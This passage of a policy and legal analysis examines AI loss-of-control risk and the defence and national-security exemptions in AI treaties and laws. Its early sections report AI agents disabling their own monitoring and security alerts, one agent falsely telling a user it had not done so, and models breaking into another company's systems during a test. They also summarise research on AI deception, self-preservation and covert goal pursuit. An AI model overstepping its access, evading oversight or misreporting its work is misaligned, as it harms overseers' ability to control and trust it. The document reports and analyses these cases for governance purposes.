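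The October cases involved much more ordinary work. On 3 October, an agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. In another case, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence but admits it has no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not class these incidents among its most severe.

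The two October cases matter because the agents disabled the means people would use to notice a worse failure, though neither is a clear loss of control, since OpenAI caught both. Armed forces depend on short orders that assume everyone understands what to leave alone, and these agents misjudged that. The false answer also means that a commander cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did, so the ministry would need logs that the agent could not alter.

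### How far the evidence goes

Before these incidents, nearly all the evidence came from laboratories. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious flaws. The rating isn't an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use, and none covers systems released after mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties.

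The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence on that point because they happened on real systems that belonged to somebody else. But they are weaker evidence that AI systems will seek resources and resist correction for their own ends, which is what Uuk and colleagues were looking for. According to public accounts, OpenAI's agents were pursuing the narrow tasks they had. An agent can do a lot of damage that way, but it is less likely to fight an attempt to shut it down.

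The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not enough to enable loss of control in the strict sense. Its finding that such behaviour appears mainly in laboratories, where models usually fail or get caught, is already outdated. The July models were caught only after reaching another company's production systems, and nobody caught the June agent at the time. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which recent models, including one of the July models, were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations.

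Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 3 requires several incidents outside the laboratory that follow a consistent pattern, and signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. The OpenAI cases would probably rate about 3, although the agents were running in tests and internal work rather than in customer products. Nobody can score a security service this way, because the scale depends on published incidents and the services don't publish theirs. Their lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

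The cases also don't provide a usable failure rate. OpenAI searched billions of runs and described a few account-level break-ins besides the Hugging Face one. That should reassure a ministry with a handful of agents more than one that runs thousands of them day and night.

### Deployment behind closed doors

All three sets of incidents involved systems that OpenAI was running internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had warned about this kind of use, which it calls internal deployment, where a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper argues that developers will use their most advanced systems in-house first, and perhaps never release some of them. These systems may have fewer safeguards and wider access than the versions customers get, and outsiders cannot assess the risks. In the worst case, a system that covertly pursues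 its own goals helps to build its successor, and nobody notices. The paper concedes that very little is publicly known about how companies use their systems internally.

The argument applies only partly to ministries. A government usually buys a model that its developer, and sometimes an outside body, has already tested. The ministry then puts the model on a closed network, connects it to its own databases and tools, and perhaps asks for a version that refuses fewer requests. Outsiders may never have examined that combination, even if many have examined the model. The October agents went wrong over specific instructions in specific jobs, which a general test of the model could easily miss. The argument applies fully when a government develops its own systems. Stix and colleagues mention in a footnote that companies might merge with government projects, and they expect most of their concerns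 to remain if that happens.

The remedies proposed for companies only partly suit governments. Defence ministries already routinely use tiered access, with security clearance where necessary. Another proposal is for companies to share information about their internal systems with relevant government agencies. This works less well when the defence ministry is deploying the system, because another agency under the same leader is not very independent. A court or a parliamentary committee with cleared technical staff would be better placed to receive the information.

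Governments seem to be moving towards more secrecy. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, think governments now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than commercial software, and they argue for independent oversight. But a government that regards a system as a strategic asset will be less willing to let anyone independent examine it.

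### Risks particular to security services

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of a system's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the things it interacts with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what its operators have authorised it to do. Systems used by security services can rate high on all three, but military use alone doesn't make a system high-stakes. The playbook from Stix and colleagues treats a military system that helps choose targets as high-stakes, but not one that transcribes archive documents.

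An AI failure does more harm when weapons or cyber tools are involved, and it is harder to catch under time pressure. The playbook defines high-stakes settings as those where a malfunction would have severe effects, and where complexity and short response times let one failure set off others. An army at war fits that description closely. Analysts as rushed as those who reportedly checked Lavender's recommendations are unlikely to notice that an agent has exceeded its instructions. Stix and colleagues would rule out giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

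Security services have legitimate reasons to ask for models that refuse less, such as planning lawful attacks, and loosening refusals does not make an agent disobey. But refusals may also stop an agent that has chosen a harmful way to reach a harmless goal, as OpenAI's models did in July when they were trying to pass a test. A ministry that has refusals removed may, less obviously, lose that protection too.

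Rivalry then discourages caution. The playbook predicts strategic pressure to give AI systems wider permissions in sensitive settings. A company that pauses its agents for a week loses money and customers, but an army that does so in wartime may lose territory. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, on militaries that grow so dependent on automation that humans no longer have meaningful control. A general with full authority to switch off a planning agent might be afraid to do so.

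Security services' closed networks can lower the risk. A network with no outside link confines a stray agent better than OpenAI's test environment did, since that still had one connection. This protects the domestic intelligence unit as long as its model only reads records and writes a list. It helps the defence ministry less, because the units that receive the agent's orders are on the same network. Closed networks also keep out the evaluators who might have found the fault.

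Command discipline and security clearance mainly constrain people. Clear rules on who may give an agent new permissions would prevent some accidents, and clearance limits how many people could tamper with it, but neither ensures that the agent interprets an order correctly. Clearance also means fewer people can spot something odd, which mattered in July, when Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion.

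The strongest point in the security services' favour is their authority to shut systems down. A ministry that runs a model on its own servers can cut the power without consulting customers or shareholders, but it may not be able to do without the model. The Pentagon's planned move away from Claude was still unfinished in September 2026. An emergency stop would be much faster, but it would leave commanders with no substitute unless they had practised working without the model.

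### Whether the operator or the reach matters more

The danger of losing control of an AI system depends mostly on what the system can reach. If a welfare office and a bank run the same model on similar records, there is little reason to expect the office to lose control more often or with worse results. A private electricity company whose agent can switch parts of the grid on and off has a system with more dangerous reach than either of them, or than an army archive. Of the twelve concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found for their playbook, two concern critical infrastructure and two concern military coordination. A rule against losing control of AI should therefore depend on what a system can reach, which for most systems means the same rule for governments and private users.

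Whether a government or a company operates an AI agent still matters, for two reasons. Only states may lawfully give an agent access to heavy weapons or military command networks, so nearly all the systems with the most dangerous access will be theirs. States can also hide a failure more thoroughly than companies can, which delays outside help in stopping it.

This supports premise 1 more narrowly than the evidence on misuse does, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a government losing control of a frontier model. The risk of losing control justifies a tighter duty for systems that can use force or break into other networks, and for systems that outsiders can't check because they are secret. The duty would cover the defence ministry's agent and a cyber agent that a contractor runs for the state, but not the welfare office's agent.

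## Exemption clauses in AI treaties and AI laws

Most of the dangers that only states pose come from armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. The governments that negotiated the first AI treaty and the first broad AI statutes treated those services differently from the rest of the state. Whether present rules leave these dangers largely unaddressed, as Premise 2 claims, depends on a few short clauses. The two most important texts are the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and the EU AI Act.

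### Kinds of exemption clause

An exclusion places a subject wholly outside a treaty or law, while an exemption leaves it inside but lets a party decline to apply the rules to it. The immediate effect is much the same, but the later effects differ. If a treaty excludes defence, the other parties have no basis for raising a military system at its meetings. If it only exempts national security, a party may still choose to apply the rules to its intelligence agency, and the others can at least ask why if it doesn't.

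Exemption clauses also differ in what triggers them. Some depend on the actor, such as a foreign police force, and are easy to apply because the actor is easy to identify. Others depend on the purpose, such as protecting national security, and cover a ministry's contractors as well as the ministry itself. A third kind depends on the system, such as one that its developer built only for military use. The last two kinds suit frontier AI badly, because a general-purpose model can summarise letters from the public and rank military targets on the same day, and only the user knows when the purpose changed.

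Exemption clauses also differ in who decides whether their conditions are met. A self-judging clause leaves this to the state that invokes it, often through wording such as "measures it considers necessary". Under a reviewable clause, a court or regulator can find that the conditions are not met. A clause without self-judging wording can still work like a self-judging one if no court has the power to hear a complaint.

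### Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention commits parties to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Article 3 defines whose AI is covered. Parties must provide for transparency and oversight, keep assessing risks, and give people enough information to contest a decision that AI substantially informed. Most of the duties require a party to "adopt or maintain measures" but let it choose which ones.

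Under paragraph 1(a), each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so a ministry cannot avoid the convention's requirements by hiring a contractor.

Paragraph 1(b) is looser. For all other private actors, a party must "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change this choice at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies directly, the EU will apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Norway has therefore accepted nearly equal rules for its civil administration and its companies, while Ukraine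 has bound its civil administration more tightly than its companies.

Under the national security exemption in paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The phrase "related to" is broad enough that a government could try to use it to exempt much of the ordinary office work at a spy agency. Because the clause depends on an activity's purpose, it also covers the agency's contractors.

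The exemption comes "with the understanding that" the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes. This is weaker than it looks. Drafters who want a condition to end an exemption when somebody breaks it usually write "provided that", as the EU did in the AI Act's clause on foreign police. The convention has no rule on what follows if an intelligence agency breaks the understanding. (The party's human rights duties under other treaties continue in any case.)

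A party can also use the exemption without telling anyone. It must declare how it will treat private companies, but not that it is leaving out its intelligence services, and its regular reports to the other parties have to cover only what it does under paragraph 1. Each party must set up independent oversight of its obligations under the convention, but that oversight need not cover exempt activities, because the obligations don't apply to them. If two parties disagree, they negotiate or choose some other peaceful means, and no court has automatic jurisdiction. Paragraph 2 does not say that each state decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but in practice each state does, because no one under the convention can overrule it.

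Paragraph 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition matters for AI agents, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. A government laboratory whose agent did the same would probably have judged the test harmless beforehand, but could hardly argue so afterwards.

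Under paragraph 4, matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. The paragraph doesn't mention international law or democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses AI is therefore at least supposed to respect the country's parliament, but the treaty sets no such expectation for an army that does so.

The gap matters because Article 5 requires parties to adopt measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. On its face, this is a rule against AI-enabled coups, but Article 3 exempts the forces that could carry one out. A leader who sent automated troops into a parliament would call it a national security or national defence operation, and would have reason to choose national defence.

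In civil administration, the convention binds states as tightly as companies, and sometimes more tightly, but it hardly binds them at all in security. In a country like Norway, a private firm outside the security field would have greater obligations under the convention than the army would.

### Ratification

The convention does not yet bind anyone. It enters into force about three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) recorded on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, it would not take effect before April 2027.

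The convention's signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and Canada, but not China or Russia. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, none of them African (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Other states can join only after the convention is in force, by invitation and with the parties' unanimous consent. Any party can leave on about three months' notice.

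States cannot add their own exceptions when they join the treaty, apart from one for federal systems. Few governments would need another, because the treaty already excludes defence and makes its application to national security optional.

### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

The convention is not yet law, but the AI Act has been since August 2024. Its main exemption clause is Article 2(3). *Article 2 Scope*, an online copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the clause beside the matching recitals (the explanatory passages at the head of an EU law, which guide courts but don't bind them). The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption covers companies as well as armies. Article 2(3) also leaves the member states' own powers over national security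 untouched.

The word "exclusively" in the EU AI Act's military exemption restricts sellers much more than users. Under recital 24, a company that markets one system to both the police and the army has to make it comply with the Act. But the recital treats each use separately, so an army's use of a civilian system for defence falls outside the Act, even if the Act covers many other offices' use of the same system.

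A military system comes under the Act if it is used, even temporarily, for law enforcement, public security or humanitarian work, and the recital makes the user responsible for its compliance. For example, the Act would apply if an army lent its image-analysis model to the police for a weekend to search crowd footage. The rule is sensible but would be very hard to enforce, because a regulator cannot see the military system before the loan and may never learn that the loan took place.

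In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers that serve both markets to need at least two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. The recital does not require this, since security services may use the compliant version for excluded purposes. A supplier would need a second version only if a service wanted something the compliant version wouldn't do. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests this may happen quite often.

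### The duties that stay with suppliers and police

The exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems, but the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, through duties on the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market. As Schwab and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then test it adversarially and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". All these duties still apply if the provider also sells the model to a defence ministry.

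These duties therefore give some indirect protection when a state uses AI for security, because the ministry starts from a model that somebody has tested. But the testing doesn't cover what the ministry adds, and the provider can't report an incident on a classified network if it never hears about it. The duties probably wouldn't apply at all to a model that a state trained for itself and never put on the market.

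The Act does cover law enforcement, so its prohibitions apply to police forces, including limits on real-time facial recognition in public and on using biometric data to infer people's political opinions. Verfassungsblog lists several articles of the Act that make exceptions for police. For exceptional reasons of public security, a regulator may allow a high-risk system to be used before the usual compliance check, and in an emergency the police may start using it and request permission afterwards. Police also register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database.

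These are true but fairly narrow exemptions. Each removes or delays a single duty, and a body other than the user has some say in the use or some knowledge of it. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added another. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law allows the activity, for example when police need such material to detect crime or testers need to check that a system won't produce it. The exception covers a specific act, and private testers can rely on it as well as the state.

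The same amendment left Article 2(3) alone but moved the deadlines. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for law enforcement according to the National Law Review, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Until December 2027, a European police force has to obey the prohibitions but not most of the rules on testing, records and human oversight that make up the bulk of the Act.

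### How the EU's highest court has limited "national security"

Member states cannot avoid EU law simply by labelling something national security. The Court of Justice of the EU has long read security exceptions narrowly, and its best-known ruling on the point came in 2020, in a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. According to Verfassungsblog, the court held that the exception covers only purely governmental activity. An intelligence agency that intercepts signals with its own equipment is outside EU law, but a state order requiring a phone company to keep its customers' records falls under EU law, and the court can review it.

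The court also defined national security as concerning the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including protection from acts that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Public security, which EU law does cover, concerns very similar interests. The two differ mainly in degree and timing, because a threat to national security is serious and either present or foreseeable, whereas the risk of crime and disorder is general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou points out that nobody can apply this test in advance, when a supplier puts a system on the market. Terrorism falls under both categories, and the police and intelligence agencies work on it together.

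The AI Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" is hard to reconcile with the ruling because it extends the exclusion to the private companies that the court had kept under EU law. Vogiatzoglou thinks the phrase arguably contradicts the case law, which would take precedence over it. She traces the wording to a clause that member states tried to insert into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, after the ruling went against them.

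The court may not agree. The 2020 ruling stopped governments from escaping EU rules that already existed. Arguing that the EU's legislators must extend a new law to national security, when they chose not to, goes further. Until somebody brings a case, the Commission and national authorities will decide how far the exclusion goes, and their decisions may differ between countries.

The ruling has a more immediate effect through data protection law, which applies alongside the AI Act. Data protection law also exempts national security, but only within the court's limits. Vogiatzoglou concludes that EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when an intelligence agency feeds a model data that phone companies or banks first collected. Almost any useful list of suspects would rely on such data. Data protection law can limit which data goes into the model and how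 long the agency keeps that data, but it is poorly suited to controlling an AI agent that exceeds its orders.

### Carve-outs in other countries

The EU's exclusion is not unusual. Schwab and colleagues read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found that carve-outs comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample", but gave no count. They also excluded every instrument on defence and national security. Governments often keep such rules unpublished, so a rule that can't be found may be secret or may not exist, and any count would mislead.

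The survey is good evidence that AI laws commonly leave out the security services. It can't show what applies to them instead, which could be detailed secret directives or nothing.

South Korea's AI framework act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". The word "developed" seems to make this exclusion narrower than the EU's, since it would leave out a general-purpose model that an army buys. But the decree sets the scope of the exclusion, so the executive decides when the law applies to itself. This is uncomfortable in a country where President Yoon sent troops to the National Assembly.

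The survey covers only places without a frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Both have similar exemptions in their internal rules. The US inventory of AI uses omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and China's guidelines for government offices leave classified systems to the secrecy authorities.

Outside security, the survey shows that governments bind themselves unevenly. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law, and half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding instrument of their own on general-purpose AI, although the AI Act applies directly in two of these, France and Germany. Yet several of the stricter duties fall on public bodies. Brazil's courts must report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must assess whether a system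 resists shutdown and whether it shows signs of deception. Japan's procurement guideline requires public bodies to report AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues object that in the Brazilian and Japanese schemes the state reports to itself, so nobody outside government can hold it to account.

The count also excludes the Council of Europe convention because it contains nothing specific to general-purpose models. It has no provision on loss of control, for instance, so a party could carry out every duty in it and still have no plan for stopping an AI agent.

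### The four cases under both texts

| User | Council of Europe convention, once in force | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare office | Must comply | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Domestic intelligence unit | The party may leave it out | Outside if the purpose is exclusively national security |
| Defence ministry | Outside | Outside |
| Bank | The party chooses how to address the risk | Inside, but the high-risk list makes an exception for detecting financial fraud |

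The EU AI Act classes systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. It also requires public bodies, but only some private firms, to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Much of a bank's fraud screening falls outside the high-risk rules, even if the bank runs the same model as a welfare office on similar records. European law will therefore soon bind this kind of government use more tightly than comparable private use, without a new treaty.

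The Act doesn't apply to the intelligence unit's list as long as the list serves only national security, whether or not an officer reads the names. If the unit passes the names to the police for an ordinary fraud investigation, the Act covers that use of the system. Data protection law covered the unit's use of bank and phone data from the start, so the person on the list could in principle rely on both laws if she found out she was on it.

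The defence ministry's agent only sends orders to units, which is a military purpose on any reading of the clause. The convention excludes defence without conditions. The only related AI-specific duties fall on the company that supplied the model.

Premise 2 is therefore right about armies and largely right about intelligence agencies, at least for rules written specifically for AI. It is mostly wrong about welfare offices in the EU, although their duties don't apply for another year. It is partly right about the police, who are covered by the Act but have exceptions and a long delay. Elsewhere the answer varies, and some jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, such as Japan and Kenya, have no binding rule written for general-purpose AI, for public or private users.

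### Why states want the exemptions, and what critics reply

One reason the EU's legislators gave for the exemption, in recital 24, is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states alone. This is a fair point about the EU's powers, even if the court reads it narrowly. It doesn't apply to a treaty among states, because they can agree to cover national security. Vogiatzoglou finds the Council of Europe's exemption particularly hard to justify, because the same organisation's European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope.

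For military AI, the recital adds that public international law is the better framework. That may well be true of lethal force, but the Council of Europe convention is itself public international law, and it excludes defence. Both texts leave military AI to other rules, and the only ones left are the older laws of war and human rights, which states agreed before AI agents existed.

The argument from operational needs is stronger. Rivals could use a published list of an intelligence agency's models to decide what to attack and what to imitate, and a duty to notify people under surveillance would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. These concerns justify keeping the information from the public, but not from everyone. The AI Act already makes that distinction for the police, whose systems go into a closed section of the database. Legislators could have done the same for intelligence agencies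 but chose not to. A government could reply that every additional reader might leak the information, which would be a reasonable objection for a small number of very sensitive systems.

Critics worry most about abuse. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology all attacked the AI Act's national security exclusion, and one fear is that governments will stretch it to cover matters such as border control. This is easier because member states have no common definition of national security. Vogiatzoglou recalls that governments already invoked national security broadly in the Pegasus affair to keep the EU from overseeing their use of spyware. She also doubts that the exclusion helps honest users much, because the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and security are very basic and a security service ought to want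 them anyway.

There is also a practical argument that states would not have signed without the exemptions. This is plausible for the United States, whose government resists outside limits on its armed forces, but it is hard to test because nobody knows how a stricter text would have fared. The exemptions have not brought quick ratification: in October 2026, more than two years after the convention opened for signature, the ratifications included no individual state. Since the convention exempts defence and national security, its demands on armies can hardly be what is holding governments back.

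## Duties states already owe under general international law

A government that keeps its military and intelligence agencies out of an AI treaty can argue that older law already binds them. Human rights law, the law of war, and the rules on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act all predate frontier AI, but they apply whatever tools a state uses.

Human rights treaties bind states, and they reach companies mainly through the laws that states pass. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, writes that governments must take reasonable steps to protect people from violations by private actors. So if the domestic intelligence unit and the bank run the same model on the same payment records, only the unit's state answers directly to a human rights court. On paper, general international law already binds state use more tightly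 than private use.

### Human rights law and the list of suspects

A government that interferes with someone's private life must meet three conditions. The interference needs a basis in law that is clear enough to limit what officials may do (legality). It must be necessary for a legitimate aim, such as national security or preventing crime (necessity). And the harm must be in proportion to the gain (proportionality). A government that relies on national security therefore has to argue for it in court, whereas under the Council of Europe's AI convention national security is a reason not to apply the rules.

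The ruling closest to AI policing is the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin protested on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of another protester. Police identified him with facial recognition, then used it again to find and arrest him. The court held unanimously that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. His protest had endangered nobody, so the interference met no "pressing social need". The court also required detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, above all when police use it live. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the ruling does not forbid the technology. A state with better rules might lawfully use it on a crowd.

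Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition. The court accepted his claim because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly, and Russia did not deny it. The people on the intelligence unit's list would find their claim harder to establish, since a model that merges records leaves them no similar evidence. Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the judgment had little practical effect there.

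The main ruling on intelligence agencies is the court's 2021 judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. It concerned bulk interception, which *Bulk Surveillance* (Ní Loideáin, 2021) describes as collecting, keeping and examining the private communications of perhaps millions of people. The court accepted that states may do this, but only with "end-to-end safeguards", because the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting messages to filtering and reading them. Britain's system at the time failed because no independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms, and analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. The court now applies an eight-part test, which includes the grounds for interception, how analysts select and examine the material, when the agency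 must delete it, and independent supervision.

Frontier models fit this scheme badly because it assumes that computers discard most messages and analysts read the rest. A model can read every message, so the most intrusive stage could come first and cover everyone. An analyst could also ask the model a plain question, such as who might be planning to disrupt a summit, and it is unclear what category of search term that would be. The court's reasoning suggests that such a system would need stricter safeguards, but the judgment does not settle whether reading by a model counts the same as reading by an analyst.

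A state might get around this by importing the list from an ally. The majority found no violation in how Britain received intercepted material that it had requested from foreign services. Five judges disagreed, four of them in Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues' *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2021).

States also owe weaker human rights duties to people abroad, because the treaties protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means its territory. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* that people abroad could complain about interception carried out in Britain. A unit that runs its model at home therefore owes some duties to people abroad too. What an army owes people whose data it gathers and processes on a foreign battlefield is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) lists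 several unsettled questions, including whether the right to privacy applies outside a state's territory and whether combatants have it at all.

### The law of war and the target list

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has three central rules for attacks. Distinction requires an attacker to aim at a specific military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires a commander to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm.

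These duties fall on people, and using AI does not relieve them of any. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, set this out in April 2025 in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. An officer must weigh all the information reasonably available, including an AI system's output, and must not become a "rubber stamp" by ordering a strike solely because the system recommended it. If analysts did spend only 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced, they can hardly have weighed all that information.

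The ICRC gives two further reasons for caution. People under stress tend to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and a model's training data can go out of date soon after a war begins because the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, expect a related problem, bias, to cause subtler harm than the policy debate assumes and to affect the duty of precaution most.

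A mistake may also enter the process well before anyone orders an attack. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, finds that armies now use AI mainly in planning, targeting and judging the effects of strikes. The law of war applies before an attack too, since it requires constant care for civilians throughout military operations. But a commander who receives a ranked list of targets may have no way to discover that an early error affected every later step.

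### Reviewing a general-purpose model as a means of warfare

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions with more than 170 parties, is the best support for the view that existing law is enough. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine beforehand whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty applies in peacetime and covers purchases, and a buyer may not simply accept the seller's assurance. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) warns that states may be tempted to accept such assurances as suppliers promise military AI that is lawful by design.

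A chatbot is not a weapon, so a state's duty to review it depends on whether it is a "means" of warfare. Buchan uses a common definition, equipment that has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" without being a weapon itself. He therefore counts systems that help pick targets, including Lavender, even if a person makes the final decision, but not systems that map terrain or help a ship navigate. The ICRC similarly says that states must review AI that forms part of the process in which they expect to use a weapon, and should consider reviewing any AI that informs decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

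Whether a state must review a general-purpose model therefore depends on how it intends to use the model. A defence ministry need not review a model that drafts replies to the public, but it must do so when staff want to use the model to rank targets. Buchan reaches the same conclusion about police surveillance software that an army decides to adopt. The change in use could be as small as a new prompt, and the ministry's lawyers might not hear of it. Intelligence analysis is harder to classify, because the same summary of intercepted calls may inform both a diplomat and a strike.

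Buchan thinks a state must review a system again after a material change. Software that guards a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, while a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. Australia plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their life, which Buchan considers more than Article 36 requires. The ICRC wants a new review whenever a state uses a system in a new way or modifies it in a way that alters its "function or effects".

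The word "effects" matters for frontier AI because models that do the same job make different mistakes. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with other suppliers' models, the job stayed the same, so a test based on function alone might find no material change. A supplier's routine update can also change a model's mistakes. Reviewers applying the ICRC's wording will catch these differences only if they look for them, for instance by repeating a fixed set of tests after every update.

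Compliance with Article 36 is poor. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct the weapons reviews it requires. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, though both review new weapons. American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, not means of warfare in general, so a planning platform such as Maven, which does not fire weapons itself, might escape review. States usually keep the results secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review was careful or took place at all.

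Even a careful Article 36 review has limits. Reviewers may be unable to explain why a model did well in testing, in which case its compliance may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". They can attach conditions, such as limiting an armed vehicle to low speeds on stable ground, and could similarly bar an agent from issuing orders near a border. But they assess only a system's normal or expected use. A leader who plans to turn an automated force on parliament will not list that as the expected use, so the review does almost nothing to prevent state misuse.

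### When the defence ministry's agent exceeds its orders

Suppose an officer tells the defence ministry's AI agent to patrol the country's own side of a disputed border, and the agent orders a unit across it. Officers recall the unit an hour later, and the neighbouring state demands an explanation. The relevant rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Lawyers generally regard the Articles as customary law. Under them, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

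Attribution is easy here because soldiers crossed the border. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the army, is the state's own, even when the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions" (Article 7). The ministry cannot avoid attribution by arguing that software issued the order or that no officer wanted it. An official's abuse of public power for private motives is also attributable to the state if he acts in an official capacity.

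Attribution is harder when an AI agent commands drones or breaks into a foreign network with no soldier in between. Article 4 applies to persons and entities, which the International Law Commission's commentary defines as natural or legal persons, including government departments, so it does not cover an AI agent. Boutin argues that attribution always rests on human conduct, which can include buying the system, setting its limits and deciding to deploy it. The less an operator could influence the result, the more those earlier decisions count. She concludes that military AI leaves no gap in state responsibility.

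Lawyers could instead treat the agent like a person acting under the state's direction or control, which Article 8 covers. Boutin is wary of this because it suggests that AI systems have legal personality. It could also reward the ministry for losing control of the agent, since the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8 excludes conduct that has "escaped from the State's direction or control". Treating the agent as equipment, for which its owner is responsible, avoids that result.

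Contractors are a more serious weakness. If national law empowers a company to exercise governmental authority, Article 5 makes its conduct in that role the state's, and Article 7 extends this to acts beyond its instructions. Otherwise, Article 8 attributes the company's conduct to the state only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to attribute all the acts of the Contras, a rebel group in Nicaragua, to the United States. The United States had funded and supported the group, but the evidence did not show effective control. A state that hires a hacking firm whose AI agent strays into a third country's hospital system could cite this ruling to argue that the intrusion was not its act.

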